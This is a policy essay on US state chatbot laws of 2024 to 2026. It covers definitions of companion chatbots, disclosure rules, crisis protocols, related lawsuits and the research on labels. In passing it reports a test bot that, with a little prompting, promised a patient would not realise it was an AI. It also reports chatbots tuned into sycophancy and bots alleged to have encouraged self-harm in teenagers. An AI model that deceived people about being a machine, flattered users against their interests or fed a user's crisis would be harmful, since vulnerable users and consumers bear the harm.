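# What US State Chatbot Bills Reveal About Legislators' Implicit Models of AI Risk

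## The chatbot bills of 2024 to 2026 and how to read a risk model from a law

Between 2024 and 2026, legislators in most US states introduced bills to regulate chatbots, and governors signed more than a dozen of them. The bills deal mainly with chatbots that people mistake for humans, "companion" chatbots that act as a friend or partner, chatbots that act as a therapist, and children's use of any of these.

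Each law rests on some account of how a chatbot can hurt someone. Security engineers would call this a threat model, which identifies a harm's source, its path, its victim and the point at which somebody could stop it. Legislators seldom write theirs out in full, but a law's definitions, duties and penalties make sense together only if certain things about chatbots and their users are true. Those assumptions make up the law's implicit risk model. For example, a disclosure duty, which requires companies to tell users they are talking to a machine, is useful only if some users would otherwise not know or would forget, and if knowing helps them.

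### How companies make a chatbot

A chatbot starts as a neural network, which is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers train it on an enormous collection of text from websites, books and computer code. Given a stretch of text, the network assigns a probability to every word fragment that might come next. The training program compares these probabilities with the actual next fragment and adjusts the numbers to make that fragment slightly more probable. After trillions of such comparisons, the network can continue almost any text in almost any voice, such as a physician's or a lovesick teenager's. It is still a poor assistant at this point. It may follow a question with three more questions, because lists of questions also occur on the web.

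Next the developer tunes the network. Staff or contractors write sample conversations for it to imitate, and then people compare pairs of its answers and mark the one they prefer. The developer fits a second model to predict these ratings and adjusts the chatbot until its answers score well. AI models now do much of the rating too. The chatbot's manner comes from whatever the raters happened to reward, rather than from a line-by-line specification. If they preferred answers that agreed with them, the chatbot will tend towards sycophancy, which means agreeing with, flattering or validating the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. A company can also design or tune its product for longer sessions and more return visits, which is called engagement optimisation.

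Finally, an operator builds a product around the model. The operator is the person or company that makes the chatbot available to the public, and may be the developer itself or a small firm that rents someone else's model. The operator writes hidden instructions that give the chatbot a persona, with a name, a temperament and perhaps a backstory. Memory software saves facts from earlier conversations and adds them to the text the model processes next time. Filters, often separate programs, scan messages for sexual content or talk of suicide and block or replace some of them.

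The stages differ in who controls them and in how hard a fault is to fix. An operator can rewrite a persona in an afternoon. Removing a habit that came from tuning usually takes more training, and the developer then has to test whether the habit is gone, because inspecting the code won't show it. State legislators have mostly aimed at the last stage. *Chatbot Laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) compares twelve companion laws and finds that all of them put the duties on whoever deploys the chatbot, and that five states (Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska) expressly shield a model's developer when a third party builds a non-compliant product on it.

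The definition of generative AI in the Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 540* (2026) mentions that developers train models on datasets and that the output emulates those datasets. This is a fair description of the first stage of training, but it omits tuning on ratings. Yet the same law requires operators to take reasonable measures against "excessive praise designed to deepen emotional attachment" in minors. The word "designed" suggests that someone planned the praise, but a chatbot can pick up a habit of praising from its raters without anyone planning it.

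### Three ways to define a companion chatbot

A companion chatbot is a conversational AI system that can sustain a human-like relationship with a user over many sessions. Some companies sell such systems. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing, quotes a news report on Character.AI, where users had made millions of bots, some mimicking parents, girlfriends or therapists. But people also confide in general-purpose assistants that were not sold as companions, so the term is hard to define in law. By February 2026, Gluck and Fryc (2026), in *Chatbot Definitional Approaches*, had sorted the definitions in state and federal bills into eleven kinds. Three of these cover the companion chatbot laws that states have enacted.

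California legislators defined the product by what it can do, whatever its maker intended. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), a companion chatbot is an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", for instance by showing human-like features and sustaining a relationship across several interactions. The bill exempts bots with only a business or technical use, video-game characters that stick to the game, and simple voice-activated speakers. Washington has a similar definition, and Eichen and Leong expect it to cover many general-purpose chatbots. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce expected the same of California's bill, and told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that reminding users of a general-purpose model that it is not human was unnecessary.

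Whether New York's first law covers a system depends on how the company designs and markets it. *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025) covers systems "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship" by remembering earlier sessions to personalise the exchange, asking emotional questions that the user did not prompt, and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. A system must do all three to be covered, so the law probably doesn't apply to a chatbot that waits for the user to bring up feelings, however attached the user becomes. It also exempts any system that its maker "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical help. Georgia, Hawaii, Oregon and Rhode Island use much the same test. The GUARD Act (a bill in Congress) and several state bills use intent alone, meaning whether the company designed or marketed the system to simulate a relationship.

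Nebraska legislators did not make a relationship part of their definition. The Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 525* (2026) applies to any AI program open to the public that "primarily simulates human conversation and interaction". It has seven exceptions, including voice assistants, tools for a narrow topic, and any chatbot that is a feature inside another kind of program, so a chatbot in a word processor may well be exempt. Colorado, Idaho and Iowa also leave out the relationship. Commentators disagree about Connecticut. Eichen and Leong group it with California, while Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, group it with Nebraska. The definition reported in IBTimes UK's *Connecticut Lawmakers Pass Landmark Bill Banning AI Sex Chatbots for Minors* supports the second reading, because it covers any AI model that simulates human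 conversation through text, audio or video.

A bill's definition of a chatbot is part of its risk model. A definition based on capability implies that a product can do harm its maker never had in mind. One based on design and marketing fits the view that the danger comes from companies that set out to build a relationship with users. A definition based on conversation implies that the danger could come from almost any chatbot, so the limits have to come from other parts of the law. In Nebraska, for example, most of the duties apply only when the user is a minor. New York moved from one of these views to another in under eighteen months. Its second law, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), covers any generative AI system with a natural-language interface that gives ongoing, adaptive responses, except business-internal systems and tools that cannot leave their assigned topic.

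### From disclosure rules to companion laws

General disclosure laws came first. Utah and Colorado passed theirs in 2024, and MultiState's *State AI Chatbot Regulation Tackles Disclosure and Safety in 2026* (2026) also lists California and Maine among the states that have enacted or amended such rules. These laws addressed an ordinary consumer-protection harm, which Cooley's *AI Chatbots at the Crossroads* (2025) describes as the risk that a business deceives people by not telling them that no live human is answering.

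Laws on companion chatbots followed in 2025. New York enacted the first on 9 May, and it took effect in November. It combined a disclosure duty with a crisis protocol, a required procedure for detecting talk of suicide or self-harm and referring the user to help. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 243 on 13 October. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* identifies it as the first with protections specific to young people. New Hampshire, Utah and Maine also passed chatbot laws that year, while Illinois and Nevada restricted the use of AI in therapy.

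The number of bills then jumped. Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026), published in March, counted 98 chatbot bills in 34 states, roughly half of them about companion chatbots. Democrats had introduced 53 percent and Republicans 46 percent, an unusually even split. A later edition of the Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) raised the count to about 126 bills in 37 states. Much of the material for the bills came from lawsuits. By March there were thirteen, most of them filed by parents whose children had harmed or tried to harm themselves after talking to a chatbot. The Forum noted how closely the bills followed the complaints. The laws of 2025 had relied mainly on disclosure and crisis referral. Many of the new bills added limits on engagement optimisation, tools for parents, and rules on what companies may do with the conversations.

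Ten more states had joined New York and California in passing companion chatbot laws by 14 July, when the Hawaii Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Disclosure and Safety Act* (2026) became law. Tobey and colleagues counted twelve such laws on 1 September, of which only New York's, California's and Hawaii's were in force. The other nine take effect during 2027. Arizona would have been the thirteenth state, but Governor Katie Hobbs vetoed its bill in June, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026).

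Two states that already had a chatbot law each enacted another in the autumn. In September Newsom signed a law requiring chatbot developers to assess the risks to children, show how they addressed them and submit to an independent audit. On 28 October Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed S. 9051-B, which bars a dozen "unsafe" features for users under 18 from 1 January 2027 (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). Adding these two to the sixteen enacted laws listed in *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) gives at least eighteen chatbot laws in fifteen states by December 2026. Tobey and colleagues also count at least eight laws that deal only with mental health. Utah's is already among the eighteen, so the combined total is at least twenty-five.

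### Five questions to put to a law

Five questions bring out the implicit risk model of a law or bill:

1. Whom does the chatbot harm?
2. What does the chatbot do?
3. Why does it do that? The usual candidates are bad design, a bad incentive, ignorance on the operator's part, malice, and training that went wrong and produced behaviour nobody wanted.
4. Who is at fault?
5. What has to be true for the remedy to work?

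The third question matters most for any comparison with alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Alignment researchers worry a great deal about training that goes wrong, but a legislator can write a whole chatbot law without considering it.

California's rule on reminders shows how the questions work. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must by default display a notice at least every three hours while the interaction continues. The notice must remind the user "to take a break" and state that the chatbot is "artificially generated and not human".

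The victim is a child whose age the operator knows and who keeps using the chatbot for three hours. A fourteen-year-old who gave a false birth date may not count, nor does one who talks to the chatbot for two hours every night. Adults get a notice only if the chatbot would mislead a reasonable person into thinking it is human. The version before the California Senate Judiciary Committee in April 2025 required a notice to every user at the start of an interaction and every three hours after that. Between April and October the legislature narrowed its idea of the victim, or at least of the victim it was willing to legislate for.

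The notice addresses two complaints about what the chatbot does, that it keeps the child talking too long and that it seems human enough for the child to forget it isn't. Neither complaint depends on the chatbot saying anything harmful, and three hours of conversation trigger the notice even if everything the chatbot says is polite and accurate.

The clause doesn't indicate what keeps a child on the chatbot, since the notice is the same whatever the cause. The record contains at least three possible explanations. Common Sense Media, an advocacy group for children, told the committee that companies intentionally design these platforms to be addictive, a claim about incentives and design. Senator Steve Padilla, the bill's author, called companion chatbots "uniquely addictive", which could be a claim about the technology itself. A magazine article that committee staff quoted at length attributed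 the appeal to sycophancy, with the AI giving users whatever they desire. The April text came closer to naming a cause. It required operators to take reasonable steps to stop their chatbots from encouraging more use or giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, as a slot machine does. That rule, which is not in the enacted law, makes most sense if operators stand to gain from those things.

The operator is at fault if it leaves out the notice. Anyone injured as a result has a private right of action, meaning they can sue for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. An operator that displays every notice complies with this clause even if the child uses the chatbot for ten hours.

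We can infer most of the risk model from the remedy. A notice at the third hour helps only if the child has lost track of the time or of a fact, reads the notice, and is able to act on it. It does nothing for a child who knows that the chatbot is software and is attached to it anyway. It also fails if the chatbot's next message persuades the child to disregard it. Georgia's legislators evidently thought of this, because they required operators to take reasonable measures against a chatbot "refuting the disclosure" to a minor. California's law has no such requirement, and the committee's staff gave no reason for choosing three hours. Georgia chose one hour for minors, and Gluck and Fryc list a failed Oklahoma bill with thirty minutes, so apparently nobody based the interval on a measurement.

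Small differences in wording can imply different models of risk. New York's 2025 notice goes to every user and states only that no human is on the other end, so the worry there is deception, and the notice is repeated only because people forget. Nebraska lets operators replace the timed notice with a disclaimer that stays on the screen. That disclaimer doesn't show users that three hours have passed, so the clause has little to do with overuse. The Nebraska Legislature dealt with overuse elsewhere and explicitly treated it as something operators cause on purpose, by forbidding them to give minors points or similar rewards at unpredictable intervals "with the intent to encourage increased engagement".

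### Which documents count as evidence

The operative text (the definitions, duties, exceptions and penalties) deserves the most weight because legislators voted on it and courts will apply it. But causes rarely appear in it.

Some bills open with findings, in which the legislature sets out the problem. Members vote on these too, but findings impose no duties and so cost little to include. The Hawaii Legislature listed its concerns at length, among them "manipulative design features intended to increase engagement time", children who rely on chatbots in a crisis, and children who believe they are talking to a sentient being. The duties that follow are more modest. Hawaii's law has an hourly reminder for minors to take a break, but an operator can choose a permanent disclaimer instead and never send it. (The operator must still keep the chatbot from discouraging minors who want to leave.)

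Staff write committee analyses for members about to vote, and each one describes the bill as it stood on a given day. The April 2025 analysis of SB 243 covers regular outside audits that the final law lacks. *SB 243 (Padilla and Becker)* (2025), the California Legislature's September analysis for the floor vote, still presented the bill as a response to "emotional manipulation risks", although the signed law contains no general ban on manipulation. Analyses also quote supporters and opponents, so a striking sentence in one may be a lobby group's opinion. A sponsor's statement is one member's case for the bill, so it is good evidence of which harm the sponsor thought would persuade colleagues, but weaker evidence of what those colleagues thought. Veto messages come from governors, who may accept the legislature's account of the harm and reject only the remedy.

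A bill is also a compromise, so the assumptions a law needs in order to make sense are imperfect evidence of what any particular legislator believes. In Hawaii, a conference committee replaced a broad definition with a narrow one at the last stage (Hawaii Legislature, *Conference Committee Rep. No. 95-26*, 2026). Drafters everywhere work under free-speech limits and federal warnings to leave AI alone, and McQue (2026) reported in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* that companies also offer them language of their own.

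## Utah and Maine: laws that make a chatbot say it is a machine

The disclosure duty is older than ChatGPT. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, passed in 2018, prohibits using a bot, meaning an automated account on an online platform, "with the intent to mislead the other person about its artificial identity" in order to deceive them into a purchase or influence their vote. Anyone who discloses the bot avoids liability. The law assumes that the wrongdoer is a person who sets out to deceive, using the bot as a tool. A company that never considered whether customers might mistake its bot for a human doesn't break this law, even if many of them do.

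Utah and Maine legislators dropped the requirement of intent, and each state put something different in its place.

### What the two states require

Governor Spencer Cox of Utah signed the Artificial Intelligence Policy Act (SB 149) on 13 March 2024. The National Law Review's *Utah Enacts First AI-Focused Consumer Protection Legislation in US* (2024) describes it as the first major state statute on private companies' use of AI. Its rule for ordinary businesses is weak. Under the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2024), a company that uses generative AI in dealings covered by the state's consumer protection laws must disclose this only "if asked or prompted by the person". Customers who are sure they are talking to a human won't ask, so the rule doesn't protect them.

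The rule makes more sense as a ban on lying to people who already suspect they are talking to a machine. Chatbots can produce such lies. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410* (2025), a staff analysis of a later bill, describes a test of a customer-service bot from the company Bland AI. In a mock call for a dermatology office, the bot had instructions to disclose that it was an AI, but with a little prompting it promised that the patient wouldn't know.

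Utah's legislators asked more of people in state-licensed occupations, who had to disclose the AI without being asked. They had to do so aloud at the start of a spoken conversation or in a message before a written one. The state's Division of Consumer Protection can impose fines of up to $2,500 per violation. A court can also make a business give up the money it earned and pay it to injured customers. The disclosure section doesn't give individuals a new right to sue.

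SB 149 also contains a liability clause, which reveals more about legislators' thinking than the fines do. A business can't defend itself against a consumer protection claim by arguing that the AI made the unlawful statement. The clause treats the chatbot's words as the company's own, like those of a brochure or a sales clerk. This applies whether a false statement came from the operator's instructions, faulty training or a customer's odd question. Utah's legislators could therefore assign liability without a theory of why chatbots produce falsehoods.

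A year later the legislature narrowed the disclosure duty (Gluck, 2025, *Overview of Utah's 2025 Enacted AI Legislation*). Under the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Amendments* (2025), the customer's question must be "a clear and unambiguous request" to trigger disclosure. Licensed professionals now have to disclose only in "high-risk" interactions, which are those that collect health, financial or biometric data, or that give personal advice someone could reasonably rely on for a significant decision. The fines stayed the same. The legislature also added a safe harbour that businesses can choose to use. The state won't take enforcement action over disclosure if the AI clearly identifies itself at the outset and throughout the interaction.

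Maine Governor Janet Mills signed LD 1727 on 12 June 2025, according to Verrill's *Maine Law Now Requires Limited Disclosures of Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). The law consists of one sentence plus definitions. The Maine Legislature's *Required disclosure of use of artificial intelligence chatbot* (2025) forbids using a chatbot "or any other computer technology" in trade and commerce in a way that "may mislead or deceive a reasonable consumer" into believing they are dealing with a human, unless the business gives clear and conspicuous notice. This applies even if the consumer doesn't ask and the business means no harm. A violation also breaches the Maine Unfair Trade Practices Act, so the attorney general can sue.

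Maine's test, which appears in neither version of Utah's law, relies on a "reasonable consumer", meaning a hypothetical ordinary buyer. This ties the duty to disclose to what people generally expect. If shoppers come to assume that every chat window on a shop's website is software, the duty will shrink without any amendment, while convincing synthetic voices on the telephone would expand it. California's legislators used a similar test in SB 243 to decide which adults should get a notice.

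The sponsor's reasons, like the bill's text, were about commerce. In the Maine House Democrats' *Committee advances Kuhn bill to protect Maine consumers*, Representative Amy Kuhn argued that consumers "deserve open and honest communications in their customer service interactions". The committee backed the bill unanimously.

### Does knowing change anything?

Utah's and Maine's laws are based on much the same account of harm. A business lets a customer mistake a program for a person, and the customer then buys something, reveals something or trusts an answer, which they would not have done had they known. A label prevents this only if the customer would otherwise make that mistake and act differently because of it.

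There is decent evidence that labels lower trust. *LLM or Human?* (2026) reviews 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which disclosing the use of AI consistently reduced trust in the people and organisations that used it. It also describes research in which AI-generated ads got higher quality ratings than human ones, and disclosure reduced that advantage. This is roughly what Maine's legislators would hope for. The effect can be small, though. In *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025), the average trust score was 3.80 for text with a human label and 3.67 for text with an AI label. Readers trusted the text less with an AI label even when a human had written it.

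Disclosure may not make a chatbot less persuasive. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a public policy. Some were told that an expert AI had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label. The messages moved opinion by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the label made no significant difference. This result is awkward for the disclosure laws because some of these readers held the false belief that the laws aim to correct, yet they weren't noticeably easier to persuade.

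Two experiments from 2026 tested labels in live conversation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. One group saw no label. Another saw a card before the chat and a banner throughout it, identifying the content as AI-generated. A third saw the same label and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its goal. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label, 13.1 with the label alone, and 6.3 with the label and instructions.

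*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people discussed a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot instructed to take their side. The banner "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect on trust, on how far people thought they were in the right, or on their willingness to make amends. A blunter banner, which warned that the chatbot might agree with users who were wrong, lowered trust slightly, but people who saw it were still about as convinced that they were right.

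These two experiments are weaker evidence against Maine's law than they seem. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked participants whom they had been talking to, 98 to 99 percent in every group said an AI chatbot, including the group without a label, so the label was redundant. Maine's duty wouldn't apply to a chatbot that nobody mistakes for a human. The results do undermine using the same label against sycophancy or pressure, where the user's mistake isn't about whether the chatbot is human. None of the three persuasion experiments tested the case Kuhn had in mind, in which a customer deciding on a purchase sincerely believes the clerk is human.

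### Reminders for people who already know

From 2025, legislators extended disclosure rules beyond commerce and required chatbots to repeat the notice at set intervals. New York and California chose every three hours. Washington did too, and its law also requires a notice at the start of the conversation, according to the National Law Review's *Washington State Passes AI Companion Chatbot Law* (2026). For minors, Georgia and Hawaii chose every hour. A customer asking about a refund needs to be told only once that no human is there, but repeating this for months to someone with an AI companion implies that they keep forgetting it, or that hearing it again will weaken their attachment.

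Linnea Laestadius, who studies public health, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media, dispute both ideas in a February 2026 opinion paper. The University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* reports that they cite several studies in which people in relationships with chatbots knew their companion wasn't human and grew attached anyway. They also suggest that knowing this may strengthen the attachment. People confide in a chatbot because it won't judge them or gossip, and confiding in someone tends to make people feel closer to them.

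Their larger worry is about isolated users. A person whose only confidant is a chatbot may feel lonelier with each reminder that it isn't human. Campos-Castillo warned in an interview for *How to signal chatbots aren't human — without emotional harm* (Higley, 2026) that reminders might even worsen suicidal thoughts in a few users. The two authors base their argument on related research, not on a test of the notices themselves, and they accept that reminders could help in less emotional conversations. They want researchers to find out when reminders should be sent.

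Examples of people becoming attached to programs they know are machines go back to the 1960s, when Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a therapist. *To chat or bot to chat* recounts how Weizenbaum's assistant, who knew what the program was, began telling it personal things. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) describes a user who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with one companion chatbot over more than a year. The user knew it wasn't human but still grieved when an update made it colder.

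Researchers draw different conclusions. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), a longitudinal study, found that even general-purpose chatbots with few human-like features can produce attachment and dependence, and it recommends constant reminders. But it concedes that designers who stress the limits of the relationship may spoil the intimacy users value, while those who hide the limits may deepen dependence.

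A trial of timed reminders in companion chatbots could settle much of this, but none seems to have been published. OpenAI added break reminders to long ChatGPT sessions in August 2025 (9to5Mac, 2025), but its announcement gave no figures on whether people took the breaks. The closest experiment is *Safety Nudges* (2026), which tested a browser tool that displays warnings beside ChatGPT and Claude. Participants saw the warnings for only about a week, and the study couldn't establish whether their behaviour changed. It cites earlier work showing that people pay less and less attention to security warnings as they repeat, and a heavy user of a companion app would see the same reminder hundreds of times a year.

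### What a fixed interval assumes

A three-hour timer makes sense if harm builds up within a single sitting, at about the same speed in everyone, and if a pause relieves it. There is some evidence that more use is worse. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) summarises longitudinal experimental work that linked heavier use to more loneliness, emotional dependence and problematic use, but it is unclear which causes which. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 981 people to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation for four weeks, and found no significant effects of either. It did not randomise how much people talked, and lonely people may talk more.

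In its advice on taking breaks from chatbots, the American Psychiatric Association cites some evidence linking long conversations to more adverse events, probably because a chatbot's safeguards weaken as the conversation goes on. If so, the problem is in the model, and reminding the user that the chatbot isn't human won't fix it. A break might help, but perhaps only if the user then starts a new conversation instead of resuming the old one.

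Other harm may not depend on how long a session lasts. *Beyond Her* (2026), a study of role-play companions, found that nearly 44 percent of vulnerable users had lower and more volatile emotional states during and after the period of use. This suggests that the damage may build across sessions and continue after people stop. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) proposes prompts that adapt to the individual, becoming more frequent as a person's use escalates. California legislators considered blunter limits. The June version of their bill, as described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), would end a child's conversation after an hour and cap the day's total across all sessions at two hours, unless a parent changed the settings.

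### The case for the label anyway

There are still good reasons to require disclosure, as long as nobody expects it to treat loneliness. An opening message or a banner is simple to program, according to the staff analysis of AB 410. Disclosure also helps people who really are fooled, such as an older customer who doesn't know that software can hold a telephone conversation. And Maine's law is easier to enforce than California's 2018 law, because an investigator can check whether what appears on the screen meets the statute, without having to prove intent as a prosecutor must in California.

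Disclosure requirements are also comparatively safe in court. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that requiring every bot to disclose, including harmless ones, would violate the First Amendment. The committee's staff replied that judges usually consider disclosure requirements less burdensome than limits on speech. AB 410 would have required every bot that could pass for human to identify itself before interacting and answer truthfully when asked, but a committee shelved it in August 2025, according to LegiScan's *Bots* (2025).

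The worst deceivers won't comply with a disclosure rule. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) puts reported US losses from "romance-baiting", in which criminals build a relationship online before asking for money, at over $4 billion. The AB 410 analysis concedes that such criminals would ignore the rule but expresses the hope that labels on bots that comply would make the public more alert. The labels might also make people less alert, if they learn to assume that anything without a label is human.

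### Deception as mistaken identity

Utah's and Maine's legislators require a label to prevent one kind of deception, a false belief about who or what is answering. One true sentence can correct that belief, so the remedy can be small. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, uses the word "deception" more broadly. It argues that a clearly labelled system can still trick users into believing that there is a sentient mind behind it. A person can accept that a chatbot is an AI and still believe that it loves them. The label also doesn't reveal a hidden purpose, and in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, disclosing the purpose was what helped. Some later bills address specific false claims, such as a chatbot's claim to hold a professional licence or to have feelings. A shop's chatbot that identifies itself as an AI and then flatters a customer into a bad purchase complies with Maine's disclosure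 rule, and whether the sale was lawful depends on older consumer law.

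## New York's 2025 law and California's SB 243: the user in crisis

New York's 2025 law and California's SB 243 both require disclosure that the chatbot is an AI, and add a crisis protocol for users who talk about suicide or self-harm. Disclosure does little for a user in crisis, so the protocol is based on a different model of harm, in which a vulnerable person shows distress, the chatbot misses it or makes it worse, and a referral to human help would have made a difference.

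### The deaths and the lawsuits

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, along with its founders and Google. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, Garcia alleges that the company designed the app to manipulate users and that her son's mental health declined severely after he began using it. The California Legislature's staff analysis for the September floor vote, *SB 243* (2025), retells press accounts of the complaint. In those accounts, Setzer grew isolated over several months and had sexualised conversations with a bot that played a television character. He told the bot that he thought about suicide, and it answered in character, as a lover who could not bear to lose him. In their last exchange he wrote about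 coming home to the character, and the bot encouraged him.

Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old in Colorado, died by suicide in November 2023. Her parents sued Character Technologies in September 2025. They allege that she told a Character.AI bot about her suicidal thoughts and that it kept the conversation going without pointing her to help.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him plan his death, and that OpenAI's monitoring software flagged hundreds of his messages but no one intervened. OpenAI denies responsibility and said in its answer to the suit that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. If both accounts are accurate, OpenAI's systems detected his distress and repeatedly referred him to help, but this did not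 prevent his death.

Only Setzer's case was public early enough to influence both laws. New York enacted its law three months before the Raines sued. California legislative staff added a sentence about Raine to their September analysis, and the Peraltas sued after the Assembly had voted.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of Garcia's suit to proceed. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling did not determine why Setzer died, but it left open that the law could place fault in the app's design. Conway treated the app as a product for claims about its design, though not for claims about the ideas it expressed, and wrote that the "harmful interactions were only possible because of the alleged design defects". The Free Speech Center carried a report that she was "not prepared" to hold that a chatbot's output is speech "at this stage", but allowed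 the company to invoke its users' right to receive that output.

Garcia settled before the case reached a jury, reaching agreements in January 2026 with all the defendants, who also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, ABC17 News reported. The terms were not available at the time.

### New York: a duty to notice

New York passed its law as part of a budget bill. It forbids offering an AI companion unless the system has a protocol "to take reasonable efforts for detecting and addressing suicidal ideation" or self-harm that a user expresses. At a minimum, the system must detect such expressions and show a notice that refers the user to a service such as the 988 crisis line. Self-harm counts whether or not the user intends to die. The law covers users of every age and has no special rules for minors.

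Only the attorney general can enforce New York's law, so a bereaved family can't sue under it. The attorney general can seek a court order and penalties of up to $15,000 a day, which go into a new suicide prevention fund.

In New York's law, the danger starts with the user, and the chatbot is expected to notice it. The law does not expressly ban a chatbot from encouraging suicide. The word "addressing" might cover that, but an operator whose chatbot displays the 988 notice and then resumes a dark role-play could at least argue that it had complied. An earlier stand-alone bill covered risks to other people as well. According to BillTrack50's (2025) summary, its protocol would also have applied to users who talked about harming others physically or financially, which the enacted law leaves out.

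New York's law defines a companion by how a company designs and markets a system, so it covers the kind of product Setzer used but may well not cover ChatGPT, which Raine used. California's definition is based on capability and probably covers both. But the California Legislature's staff contrasted "general-use models such as ChatGPT" with companion chatbots in the same analysis that gave Raine's death as a reason for the bill.

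### California: a duty about the chatbot's own words

SB 243 began with a duty similar to New York's. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2025) describes a version that required operators to have a protocol for "addressing" suicidal thoughts that a user expressed. The enacted law requires a protocol to keep the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and the protocol must include referring users who express such thoughts to a crisis service. The law therefore treats the chatbot as a possible source of the danger, as well as something that may fail to detect it. Operators must publish the details of the protocol on their websites, and they may not let a chatbot engage with users without one.

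Most of the other duties apply only when the operator knows the user is a minor. Besides telling these users that the chatbot is an AI and sending them the three-hour reminders, the operator must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or directly telling them to engage in sexual conduct. Operators must also warn all users that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.

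From 1 July 2027, operators must report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they made in the previous calendar year. They must also describe their protocols for handling users' suicidal thoughts and for keeping the chatbot from responding with suicidal content. Operators must use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", and the office will post data from the reports online.

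The private right of action, which also covers court orders and legal fees, may be hard to use after a suicide. The family would have to connect the death to a breach, and the statute requires the operator to maintain a protocol, not to ensure that it works every time. But SB 243 doesn't displace other law, so families can still bring product liability claims like Garcia's.

### What SB 243 lost

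Padilla's bill initially focused on minors and product design. Common Sense Media (2025) endorsed it in February for "restricting usage of engagement tactics harmful to minors", among other reasons. By April it covered users of all ages. It limited rewards and encouragement of more use, and it required outside audits. It also required operators to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts in users and how often a chatbot itself raised the subject of suicide.

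All of this was gone when the bill reached the governor. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses told senators in *Companion chatbots* (2025) that the Assembly's amendments "significantly narrow" the bill. The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, withdrew its support over the amendments of 4 September. It objected to the loss of the audits, to new exemptions for video games and smart speakers, and to protections that depend on operators knowing a child's age, which it said they could easily ignore. It wrote that the bill would give parents "a false sense of protection". When the Assembly passed the bill 59 to 1, six days after those amendments, the official list of supporters had three names and did not include Common Sense Media.

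The April version was based on a fairly complete theory of the harm, in which operators encourage heavy use, heavy use becomes compulsive and isolates the user, and some isolated users reach a crisis. The final law addresses only the crisis, apart from a break reminder for known minors. This is a large change in the risk model, because an operator can now make a companion as absorbing as it likes and still comply, as long as it has a crisis protocol.

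The loss of the count of how often chatbots brought up suicide also matters. The enacted law makes operators responsible for what their chatbots say about suicide, and that count was the only figure the state could have used to judge whether they were succeeding. The number of referrals is much harder to interpret, because it could rise if more users are in distress, if detection has improved, or if the software is raising false alarms.

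Legislators may still have believed in the longer chain. The Electronic Frontier Foundation argued that the limit on rewards would face strict scrutiny, which requires the state to show a compelling interest and a narrowly drawn rule. It doubted that addiction to chatbots was serious enough to justify the limit. It thought the crisis protocol was open to the same challenge, and too vague, but conceded that the state probably has a compelling interest in preventing suicide. The protocol was therefore easier to defend in court than the limit, which would give legislators a reason to prefer it whatever they believed about addiction.

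### How well chatbots notice distress

The protocol depends first on detecting danger, which chatbots do fairly well when the danger is explicit. In a 2025 study, Ryan McBain and colleagues at RAND, a research institute, wrote 30 hypothetical questions about suicide and asked 13 clinicians to rate how risky each would be to answer. They put every question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times, each time with no prior conversation. The chatbots consistently avoided direct answers to high-risk questions but didn't become steadily more cautious as the risk increased, according to the summary in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026).

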